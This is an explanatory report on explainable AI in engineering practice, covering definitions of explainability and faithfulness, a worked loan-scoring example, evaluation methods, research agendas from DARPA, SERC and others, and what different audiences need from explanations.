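# Explainability of AI systems in engineering practice: what explanations are needed and how they are measured

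## What does it mean for an AI system to explain itself?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research and engineering that tries to give people understandable reasons for what AI systems do. It studies AI-enabled systems, in which software, hardware and people work together and at least one component is an AI model. An explanation is information for a person about why such a system or its model behaved as it did, or about how it behaves in general. Explainability is the degree to which the system can give its audiences the explanations they need. An audience is a group of people who need an explanation for a particular task, such as developers looking for a fault or applicants who want to know why a lender turned them down.

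The idea of an AI system explaining itself is older than present-day machine learning. MYCIN, an early 1970s research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used rules written by people, so it could list which ones had contributed to a diagnosis.

### Why a trained model carries no readable reasons

When a programmer writes a rule that refuses a loan after a missed payment, somebody has decided on each line of the code. An engineer can find the rule, read its named variables, and usually consult a document or a colleague to learn why it is there. In machine learning, developers choose the general form of a model, which contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure then changes those numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses the value of an individual parameter for a reason, so an engineer cannot look up why it has that value.

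A structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, even to someone who can inspect all of it, according to *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, a March 2025 draft technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The draft therefore distinguishes two kinds of "black box". A closed box is one from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is one whose decision process people cannot follow from its structure or content, whatever access they have.

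Parameters also encode regularities in the examples whether or not they would be good reasons for a decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor would have been surprised to read a written rule that "asthma lowers the risk", but a trained parameter has no label stating the pattern it encodes.

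### Three words with unstable meanings

Trained models are usually said to lack explainability, interpretability or transparency, but sources define these terms differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why, including what the decision means to the user. Lipton uses transparency to mean understanding the mechanism by which a model works, which is close to what NIST means by explainability. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 practitioners took interpretability to mean understanding the model's internals regardless of any specific output, almost the reverse of NIST's usage. Zhong (2026),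 in *GFGE*, finds that some authors insist on distinguishing interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably.

In a specification published in September 2025, ISO/IEC acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts explainability as the umbrella term. It defines an explainable system as one that allows a particular group of people to understand why it behaves as it does. Transparency is then best reserved for the wider practice of disclosing appropriate information about a system, such as its data sources, design choices and known limits. A lender can publish all of this and still leave a rejected applicant with no idea why they were refused. The word "interpretable" in a requirement does not specify what people should be able to find out about a model, so an engineer has to ask whoever wrote the requirement.

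"Explanation" has no agreed definition. A recent proposal from requirements engineering, the discipline of turning needs into specifications, is useful because it lists what a definition must specify. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative member of a target group understand some matter, in a particular context and with a particular goal. The same sentence can therefore be an explanation for a maintenance engineer but not for a customer. The paper's running example is a smart coffee machine whose owner gets notifications through a separate home app, and its definition allows the system that explains to be different from the system being explained. The phrase "explaining itself" is therefore imprecise, since another component very often does the explaining, and nothing guarantees that its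 explanation is correct.

### A small loan-scoring model

An example small enough to check by hand makes these distinctions easier to keep apart. Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans. The model takes three features of an applicant, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: a missed payment on one credit file
- B: a missed payment on a second credit file
- C: high debt

Training produces this refusal score:

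s = 0.1 + 0.5·max(A, B) + 0.2·C

The term max(A, B) is the larger of A and B, so it is 1 if either file shows a missed payment and 0 if neither does. The lender refuses at a score of 0.5 or above. Only four outcomes are possible.

| Missed payment | High debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| On neither file | No | 0.1 | Accept |
| On neither file | Yes | 0.3 | Accept |
| On one file or both | No | 0.6 | Refuse |
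| On one file or both | Yes | 0.8 | Refuse |

An applicant with all three features scores 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8 and gets a refusal.

Features A and B are redundant for this applicant. Clearing the missed payment from either file alone leaves the score at 0.8, because the other file still sets the maximum to 1. Clearing both lowers the score to 0.3, and the applicant is accepted. Someone who tests the features one at a time would conclude that neither missed payment matters, although together they determine the outcome. Many explanation methods have difficulty with this kind of redundancy.

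Debt, by contrast, adds 0.2 to every score but never changes a decision, as the table shows. So "What raised the score?" and "What caused the refusal?" have different answers for the same applicant.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The loan model is interpretable because a person can follow its logic directly. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretable models as having decision logic that is explicit by design and no more complex than a person can follow. Lipton gives a real example from credit scoring, noting that the American company FICO used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and cited interpretability as a reason.

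The alternative to an interpretable model is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training, for instance by assigning each feature a share of the output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that the way forward is to design interpretable models in the first place. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, later acknowledge that many modern models, such as large language models, have no known interpretable design, though they still prefer interpretable models where feasible. Post-hoc methods are often the only option for models without such a design.

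Calling a type of model "interpretable" doesn't guarantee that people can follow it. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) goes further and treats inherent interpretability as a claim that someone has to verify. Its cautionary example is attention, a component of many language models that computes how much weight to put on each word of a text. Researchers at first took those weights as a built-in explanation of the output, but later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

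Explanations can also be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses the rejection of a particular loan application as its example of a local question, and suggests that global understanding matters more for someone looking for bias. For the applicant who scored 0.8, "there is a missed payment on at least one of your files" is a local explanation of the refusal. "Any missed payment leads to refusal, and high debt alone never does" is a global one. An auditor could not infer the global explanation from the local one without looking at other applicants.

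### Faithful, or merely convincing

Suppose the lender now adds a component that writes refusal letters. Its developers trained it on past letters by loan officers, who often gave debt as the reason. For the applicant with all three features, it produces a polite paragraph saying that the applicant's debts are too high.

The letter is wrong about why the lender refused the loan, although the applicant does have high debt and lenders do worry about debt. Without the debt, the score would be 0.6 and the lender would still refuse. An applicant with the same debt and two clean files scores 0.3 and gets the loan. An applicant who believes the letter may spend a year paying off debts and then be refused again.

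Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does (other sources say fidelity, validity or explanation accuracy), from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. The letter is plausible but unfaithful. They describe the general case, in which a text generator learns from explanations that people wrote, so plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation may take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Language models make this problem more common because they are best at producing fluent text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation from such a model can be coherent and persuasive while missing the computations that influenced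 the output.

Some formal definitions allow this. The ISO/IEC draft lets an explanation express a "justification", meaning information that would be sufficient for choosing the decision, whether or not it affected the system's decision process. If the lender's policy excluded bankrupt applicants, a letter citing bankruptcy would qualify, even though the loan model has no bankruptcy feature.

People also cannot detect unfaithfulness by reading an explanation more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. The debt letter is easy to refute only because we can see the formula. With an opaque model, someone has to test the explanation against the model's behaviour, and the available tests are indirect.

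Showing that an explanation helps people do a task does little to show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. The system highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions as a result, even though none of the highlights correctly shows what the model relied on.

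An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. A complete printout of a large model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but would help nobody. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which a person learns, correctly, that the outcome would have been different had they been of another age or race, but cannot act on that information. The paper holds that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely sufficient, with an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output. That exception seems right for the highlighting system, provided nobody later uses its highlights to audit or repair the model.

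### Three levels of evaluation

The kind of evidence an evaluation collects matters because there are two separate questions to answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels by how much they involve people and real work, and later authors still use this scheme.

**Application-grounded evaluation** tests explanations by having experts use them in the real task, or in part of it. The lender would ask loan officers to review applications, including some the model had scored wrongly, and count how many errors the officers caught with and without explanations. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest measuring how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. This level of evaluation gives the strongest evidence that explanations are useful, but it takes the most time and expert labour.

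**Human-grounded evaluation** uses a simplified task that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the output to change. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. Their accuracy is called simulatability. These tasks measure different things. A participant who had learned from the debt letter would predict acceptance for someone with one missed payment and no debt, and would be wrong because that person's score is 0.6. The same participant might well prefer the debt letter if asked only to choose between explanations.

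*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a study from Zofia Frackowiak's master's thesis in which 148 respondents saw photographs of animals, with regions highlighted by three explanation methods, and selected the explanations they thought best. One method won clearly, with 1,045 points against 763 and 643. For some animals, though, the scores correlated strongly with the body parts that respondents had said they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. The scores are therefore evidence about the explanations' plausibility to respondents, and the image classifier could have been relying on something else entirely.

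**Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. It measures a formal property of an explanation, such as how few features it mentions or how closely it matches the model's outputs, as a proxy for its quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property is a reasonable proxy. Without such experiments, a poor explanation can score well. For example, the debt letter does very well on a measure that rewards brevity because it names a single feature.

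Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend choosing the level of evaluation that matches the claim being made. According to Stefanowski, the level that requires no human participants currently dominates research. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers agreed with the researchers' in 88% of a sample of 25. The survey also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where studies with people are more common.

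## Why do research agendas make explainability a priority?

Engineers wanted AI systems to explain their conclusions well before machine learning made explanations hard to produce. Rule-based expert systems such as MYCIN could show a trace of the rules behind a conclusion. Developers could read the trace to find faulty rules, and doctors could read it to decide whether to believe the advice. According to the US National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), these traces improved trust and insight into the system's reasoning.

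They still made poor explanations for many users, at best containing more than the user wanted to know and at worst relying on a kind of reasoning the user did not understand. Gunning and Aha (2019) add in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation, and that the early systems proved too brittle for real-world problems.

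### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the US defence research agency, took up the subject again for machine learning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, outlined a programme on explainable models, the interfaces that present explanations, and the psychology of explanation. The programme began in May 2017 and ran for four years. It was intended for end users who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which recommendations to pursue. DARPA wanted such users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" implies that a good explanation should sometimes lower a user's trust.

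In DARPA's explainable AI program, eleven teams worked on models and interfaces, and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified deep neural networks to learn more explainable features or to generate explanations, and others built models with a more interpretable structure. A third approach was to experiment on a black-box model and infer a simpler model of it. DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, with the best-performing methods often the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this assumption with a graph that they call notional, so the graph does not test it.

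DARPA also held that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked. The planned evaluations would compare a system that explained every output with the same system giving partial explanations or none, and with a state-of-the-art system that could not explain its outputs. The teams were to measure how satisfied users were, how well they understood the system, how well they performed the task and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

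### Explainability as a quality attribute

Software engineers approached explainability as a quality attribute, a property by which stakeholders judge a system. In *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems*, Pons and Ozkaya (2019) named five attributes that they expected to drive the success of AI-enabled systems in the public sector: security, privacy, data centricity (designing a system around the structure and behaviour of its data), sustainability (keeping it working as data and models change at different rates) and explainability. They wrote the paper for the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

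As a quality attribute, explainability shapes a system's architecture, and Pons and Ozkaya hold that specifications should state such attributes on a measurable scale. One design they suggest stores the intermediate stages of a prediction so that users can look at them later. A team that thinks of this only after building the system may find that the data it needs no longer exist.

Their main example is software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that helps a clinician choose a treatment. The clinician needs to understand the program's suggestion well enough to be confident that the treatment is right for the patient. The patient will not trust the recommendation unless the clinician can give a reasonable explanation for it. Pons and Ozkaya write that opaque systems are often blocked from real use where the legal and ethical stakes are high. They expect better explanation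 techniques to help the public sector deploy systems that it now considers too risky. Their position paper argues from examples and does not measure how often a missing explanation has stopped a deployment.

### How much weight later agendas give it

In June 2023, about 70 people from US agencies, laboratories and companies met to set priorities for software and AI engineering. The workshop's report, *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering*, comes from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on information technology. The report describes explainability as a crucial challenge for patent examiners, who would use AI to search large databases and would need to understand how it had searched, especially when dealing with inventors. It also warns against treating explainability as a proxy for trustworthiness, because many AI systems cannot cogently explain their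 conclusions. *AI Engineering*, an agenda that 28 participants drew up in November 2023 for ERVA, an alliance of engineering researchers, calls in its summary for safe, secure, reliable and trustworthy systems and does not mention explainability.

The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university centre that works for the US Department of Defense, has varied in how much it emphasizes explainability. *The Updated SERC AI and Autonomy Roadmap* (McDermott, 2024) included it as a research item. SERC's *Archimedes Workshop 2024 Workshop Report* (2024), from a June meeting with three European partners, describes explainability as an extra layer that communicates what engineers have done to make a system trustworthy. The partners saw a need for it because users, and even auditors, often cannot observe that engineering directly. SERC's report on a larger workshop in September 2024 lists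 "improving AI explainability" among future research priorities, but the list seems to come from the June discussions, so the two reports are not independent support.

By September 2025, the key points from SERC's next workshop covered continuous testing, deliberate stress-testing, layered safeguards and traceable records of decisions, but not explainability. Google's Gemini partly generated the key points, so the omission is only weak evidence that the engineers had changed their minds.

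US government policy has made the subject more prominent. America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. The resulting research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The agenda defines interpretability as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people, which is close to what this report means by "explainability".

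Some of the challenges DARPA sets out are new since its first programme. AI agents set goals, plan, use tools and update their memory over many steps, so operators need to know why a system took a whole sequence of actions. DARPA also wants software to generate explanations automatically, because expert analysis of each model does not scale. It warns that automatic explanations could be "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead to dangerous over-trust, so it asks for continuous verification of the explanations.

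### Which of these reasons need an explanation?

Most of these agendas justify explainability by appealing to trust, but they also give at least five reasons that are more specific. Testing or monitoring could meet much of the need behind some of these reasons.

The clearest engineering use of explanations is finding faults. Monitoring can show that a system has started to fail without showing why. In SERC's June 2024 report, the Dutch partner TNO-ESI asks how engineers can tell whether an AI component or some other part caused a failure, and how they can then trace the component's decisions. Explanations can also expose faults that ordinary tests miss. In the pneumonia case that Lipton retells, the model rated asthma patients as low-risk. A test on further records from the same hospitals would have counted those ratings as accurate because the records contained the same pattern, so someone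 had to see the pattern to recognise the danger. An explanation identifies only a possible cause, so the engineer still has to change that cause and check that the behaviour changes with it.

Explanations also seem attractive for verifying behaviour that tests cannot cover. The loan model has three yes-or-no features, so an engineer can learn what it will do without an explanation by testing all eight possible applicants. With 40 such features, there would be about a trillion possible applicants. According to NITRD, participants in the 2023 workshop observed that models were growing faster than verification techniques were improving.

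A faithful global explanation would help here, since "any missed payment leads to refusal" also covers applicants on whom the model was never tested. But if the model is opaque, someone must first establish that the statement is faithful, usually by testing the model, which again leaves some cases untested. Explanations are more useful for suggesting where to test. SERC's 2025 workshop favoured searching deliberately for inputs that break a safety assumption. The NITRD workshop proposed that AI tools produce evidence that others can verify independently, much as some code comes with a proof of its own properties. Either approach could support a safety claim without explaining the model.

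Certification depends on what evidence a regulator will accept. Pons and Ozkaya note that many of the AI technologies approved or cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input and do not change with use. A locked model can still be entirely opaque, so the regulator seems to have cared less about explainability than about the software staying the same after testing, so that conventional assurance methods still applied. An explanation is essential for certification only when the rules require one, as some aviation guidance does.

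Operators have to decide when to accept a system's output and when to override it. The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, from explainability, which provides the reasons for an action or recommendation afterward. In fast-moving work, the committee expects people to decide mainly from the display because they have no time to absorb an explanation. Explanations would help them understand the system better before the next such decision.

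One experiment that the committee cites added information to a display in stages. Showing the system's reasoning raised correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding the system's uncertainty raised correct use by only another 2% but correct rejection by 14%. The result supports good displays, but it also makes the committee's distinction less clear, because the display included reasons. The committee also warns that explanations, even those that tell people nothing new, can cause over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs. A reliable display and a tested error rate may help an operator more than an explanation untested with users.

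Testing is least able to replace explanation when the goal is accountability. A test report can show how often a lender's model makes mistakes, but a rejected applicant wants to know why the model refused them. Records can provide part of the answer. DARPA wants tools that keep verifiable records of a system's interactions, so that operators can assign responsibility for failures that develop over many steps, even without access to the model's internals. But someone must still work out the reason for a decision from the recorded inputs and outputs. That explanation must be faithful, because a letter that wrongly blamed debt for the refusal would mislead an investigator as well as the applicant.

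### The sceptical case

In *Explainability won't save AI*, a Brookings commentary, the researcher Jessica Newman argues that explainability in practice serves engineers first and largely fails users and affected communities. Her main evidence is a 2020 study of 20 organisations, with interviews of roughly 30 people. Most deployments were internal, and engineers and research scientists used explanations as sanity checks and to find spurious correlations. It was hard to give explanations to end users because of privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good enough information in real time. Above all, the organisations were unclear about what they wanted explanations to achieve. In a second 2020 study, 20 design practitioners at IBM reported that the available techniques largely failed to meet users' expectations.

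Newman also argues that understanding a system does little for people who cannot change it. Students in England protested after learning that a simple algorithm had assigned their exam results, giving weight to their schools' past performance and so favouring rich schools. Writing for Brookings, Newman concludes that explanations will produce trust only alongside testing, evaluation and accountability measures that fix the problems they expose. It may be better to avoid deep learning for some high-stakes decisions.

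The National Academies committee favours more research on explainability, but it accepts that a deep, causal explanation of some learned systems may not be possible. The practical problem may then be to decide when using an unexplainable model is warranted.

The sceptics' evidence counts against the expectation that explanations alone will make people trust AI systems, but it does not show that explainability deserves less attention. When engineers use explanations to catch a spurious correlation before release, the people the model would have harmed benefit without ever seeing one. The English students could object to the algorithm because they knew what it did, and their knowledge helped accountability even if it did not build trust.

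The interviews are also several years old. In a recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 50% of respondents said they had intended their explanations for domain experts outside machine learning, and 29.4% for non-experts. Machine-learning researchers and practitioners were still the most common audience, at 61.8%. Some of the explanations may never have reached their intended audience.

### Has the research followed the need?

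That survey is part of a position paper presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, producing methods before settling what they are for or how to tell whether they work. They want the field to prioritize four unsolved problems: defining what an explanation should achieve, specifying the properties it needs, evaluating it, and connecting it to actions a person can take. They do not ask anyone to stop developing methods.

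Their first piece of evidence is the review of 617 papers cited earlier for its figures on faithfulness and user studies. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. By its count, 77% of the papers offered a new method as their main contribution, and about 17% proposed a new evaluation metric. About 20% emphasised theory, but only 11% contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability.

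The smaller percentages are uncertain. The researchers checked 25 answers, only about one for each of the 20 questions, and the result is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 96%. If the model wrongly answered yes for one paper in nine, it would report that 11% of papers contained a formal definition even if none did. The 77% figure for new methods is much less sensitive to errors of this size. The questions also concern what papers claim, so a "yes" for a user study doesn't show whether the study was good.

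The paper uses the term "XAI methods" only for post-hoc methods. But according to the model's answers in the appendix, only 25% of the papers were primarily about post-hoc explanations, while 50% were about models that are interpretable by construction. Many of the new methods are therefore probably not the kind the paper mainly criticises. A check on two 2025 conferences in computer vision and language processing gave broadly similar results. New methods dominated and formal definitions were even rarer, but user studies appeared in 19% and 20% of the papers, compared with 11% in the main review.

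Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. They excluded nine who had used only interpretable models, leaving 34 with experience of post-hoc methods. Respondents could choose several answers to each question.

| Answer | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution, which scores each input feature | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
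| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check explanation quality | 44.1% |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 44.1% |
| Had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow | 38.2% |

The answers about checking explanations are more worrying than the admission that people did not know how to check them. The most common check on correctness, which 44.1% used, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge. This tests whether an explanation is plausible, and the lender's debt letter would pass. Another 35.3% used a quantitative metric, and 11.8% ran a user study. Almost a quarter had not evaluated correctness, and most of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

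Even so, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly and 32.4% said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The two results are compatible, since a user who cannot check an explanation can still feel helped by it.

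The survey is too small to estimate how common these problems are. The 44.1% who did not know how to check quality were 15 of the 34 respondents. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the plausible range would be roughly 29% to 61%. About 71% of them worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the results provide little evidence about engineers who maintain deployed systems. The results are better read as a list of difficulties that experienced users of these methods encounter.

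Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections to their programme. One is that the field is too immature for foundations, because many existing methods are broken and refining them would waste effort. They reply that foundations could consist of clear goals and tests for future methods rather than theorems about today's. Another objection is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now, while theory may take years. They answer that neglecting foundations is short-sighted, but this is more a prediction than a rebuttal, and their own respondents' satisfaction gives the objection some support.

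The remaining objection is based on the history of deep learning, where working methods came before theory. The reply to this objection is more convincing. Deep-learning researchers could use shared benchmarks to check whether a new method predicted better, so they could discard failures without a theory. Explainability has no equally clear measure of progress, so researchers could produce many new methods and leave engineers no better able to choose among them.

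The paper ends with a checklist under which researchers should state a precise objective, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that fits the objective, name a concrete use, and run an evaluation with people in that setting. It gives "helps trust" as an example of a vague use. Enhancing trust was a goal for 58.8% of the survey's respondents, making it as common as understanding patterns in data and more common than debugging.

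## Who needs an explanation, and what for?

More people need explanations as a system moves into use. During development, it is mostly researchers, data scientists and domain experts who need them, to improve the model. After deployment, engineers, managers, customers, regulators and auditors need them too, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). An explanation that helped the development team may therefore reach people with a quite different task.

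Researchers have grouped the people who need explanations in several ways. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes developers, theorists who study how models work, ethicists concerned with fairness and accountability, and users. The "users" of an insurance tool include both the employee who operates it and the client whose policy it prices. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) would class the employee as a user and the client as an affected party. Its other three classes are developers, regulators and deployers, who decide where to use a system. For an engineer, grouping people by the decision they have to make is more useful.

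| Audience | Question | Decision | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Why does the model make these errors? | Whether to change the data, features or model | Feature attributions and influential training examples, compared across many cases |
| System integrators and testers | Which component failed, and when will it fail again? | What to repair and what to test next | A trace through all components, with examples of failures |
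| Operators and expert decision-makers | Should I accept this output? | Accept, check or override | A short reason in the terms of their field, with a warning about unusual cases |
| Managers and buyers | What can the system do, and where does it fail? | Whether to buy or deploy it, and for which tasks | A global explanation with known limits and the origin of the data |
| Auditors and regulators | Does it follow the rules for everyone? | Approve, restrict or stop it | A global explanation that they can check against records |
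| Accident investigators | What did the system detect and do, and why? | What caused the accident and what must change | A timeline from logs, with tests of what would have prevented it |
| People subject to a decision | Why did I get this result, and can I change it? | Contest, correct a record or reapply | A faithful reason in plain words, with changes that would alter the result |

### When the explanation does not fit the task

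Developers often need to find patterns across many cases, which an explanation of one case cannot show. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a company whose software detected drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers used heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output. They found that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. But they could not combine heatmaps across 100 million frames to see what the false alarms had in common.

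Integrators and testers can miss a fault outside the model if they only have an explanation of the model. Suppose the lender's software records a missed payment whenever it fails to retrieve a credit file. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would give "missed payment" as the reason for the refusal, without showing that the retrieval had failed.

Preece and colleagues warn that heatmap highlights without an obvious meaning can make a system seem alien to operators and so reduce their trust in it. Highlights that look sensible may instead confirm what operators already believe, unless the explanation also includes cases in which the output would have been different. Users may also reject a technically sound system if its developers never found out what users needed, according to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study.

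A vendor can impress managers and buyers with a few well-chosen local explanations that don't show where the system fails. A company that outsources development is still primarily responsible for ensuring that the system can produce an explanation, according to *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. The company therefore has to ask about explanations before it buys. The ICO is reviewing the guidance after a change in the law.

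Local explanations are also a poor basis for an audit, because a lender could give a reasonable explanation for each of a thousand refusals and still have accepted similar applicants. Langer and colleagues expect affected people to care more about whether a system treated them fairly as individuals, and regulators to care more about fairness in general, which calls for global explanations.

Accident investigators need to reconstruct a sequence of events. For *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) interviewed 26 people about crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. They asked what the system had perceived, how it had steered and braked, why it had disengaged and how its designers had trained it. A heatmap of the last camera image would help answer only the first of these questions. The interviewees included drivers,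 pedestrians, first responders, lawyers and developers, so the study is only indirect evidence about what professional investigators need.

People can receive a lot of information about a decision that affects them without learning why it was made. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* separates outcome-based explanations, which make the reasoning behind a result clear, from process-based ones, which show that an organisation designed and used its system responsibly. A loan applicant given only a process-based explanation would not learn why the lender had refused the loan.

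### One refusal, four questions

Four people might want to know why the lender refused the applicant who has all three features and a score of 0.8.

A developer who wants to know whether the second credit file is worth paying for would be wrong to rely on an explanation of one case. In this refusal, ignoring the second file leaves the score at 0.8, which suggests that the file is not worth paying for. But another applicant, with no debt and one missed payment on the second file, scores 0.6 and is refused. Without that file, the applicant would score 0.1 and get the loan.

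A loan officer has to decide whether to override the refusal. If the applicant disputes one of the missed payments, the officer needs to know that the other is enough on its own for a refusal. If both files record the same mistake, the correct score is 0.3 and the applicant should get the loan. A useful explanation would name both entries and state that either is enough for a refusal.

An auditor compares the model with the lender's policy. If the policy commits the lender to considering debt, the auditor needs to know that debt does not change the decision for any of the eight possible applicants. To check whether missed payments act as a proxy for a characteristic that is unlawful to use, such as ethnicity, the auditor would need data that the model does not use.

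The applicant wants to know what to do next. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) takes a list of question types from an earlier study of designers at IBM. The list includes "why", "what if", "how to be that" (what would change the outcome) and "how to still be this" (what would leave it the same). Here, correcting both files would change the outcome, but correcting only one or paying off the debt would not. The applicant also needs to know which steps won't help, because those steps take time and money.

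### What practitioners asked for

Most accounts of what each audience needs come from researchers' own reasoning. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems, including former military personnel, government and private-sector scientists, and consultants. All were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees, and 16 were men. The researchers asked them which systems they relied on, how those systems had been explained to them, and when knowing more would have helped. The interviews averaged 23 minutes.

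Participants wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. For example, people who train users need a collection of edge cases, situations near the limits of what a system can handle, so that users can recognise when they are approaching one. More than half of the participants said they needed to know about the data, including what the system was trained on and whether that data matched the situation at hand. Fewer said they wanted to understand the model's inner workings.

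Many participants had to explain a system to somebody else. Thirteen of the 18 talked about what other people needed to understand, and this came up more often than their own needs. One described having to give a commander an answer without knowing how the system had reached it. A good explanation for someone in that position must still make sense when repeated to a person with less time and less technical knowledge.

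Only about half of the participants said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they received. Some trusted the developers, and others preferred to change the inputs and watch what happened. This doesn't mean that half of users can do without explanations, because the numbers depended heavily on the question. Only three participants explicitly said that they wanted to know how the AI works, but 11 described circumstances in which they or others would need to look into the technical details, which suggests that the need varies with the task.

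All but two participants had worked in more than one role, so Hoffman and colleagues advise designers to plan for roles instead of fixed groups of people. Their "playbook" lists what people in each role want explained, which experts they need to reach, and what designers should be careful about. Participants often got their best explanations by talking to developers, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that every delivered system include a way for users to send questions to its developers.

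The sample was small and heavily weighted towards defence work, and the researchers did not aim to interview people subject to automated decisions. XAITK's *Stakeholder Playbook*, a web version of the guidance, acknowledges that more interviews with diverse stakeholders are desirable.

### From an explanation to a satisfied need

Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications that linked explainability to some need, such as fairness, trust or finding errors. Most of these publications claimed that explanations would help but did not test this. Langer's team also used common sense to match some needs to audiences, so their list is better read as hypotheses than as a record of what people want.

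Their main contribution is a model of how an explanation is supposed to work. An explanation method produces information, which improves a person's understanding of the system, and that understanding helps satisfy the person's need. Context affects the last two steps. For instance, people may understand less from the same information under time pressure, and they may need to understand more when the stakes are high.

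The chain can break at any step, as the loan applicant's case shows. A method that tests one feature at a time finds no effect from either missed payment, so its results are useless for explaining the refusal. A better method might produce the right information in a form that the applicant cannot follow, such as the formula with its max(A, B) term.

An applicant who fully understands the refusal may still be dissatisfied, because an explanation cannot remove the two missed payments if they are genuine. Langer and colleagues therefore distinguish between being able to judge whether a system is fair and the system being fair. Explanations contribute directly to that judgement, but someone still has to change the system if it is unfair.

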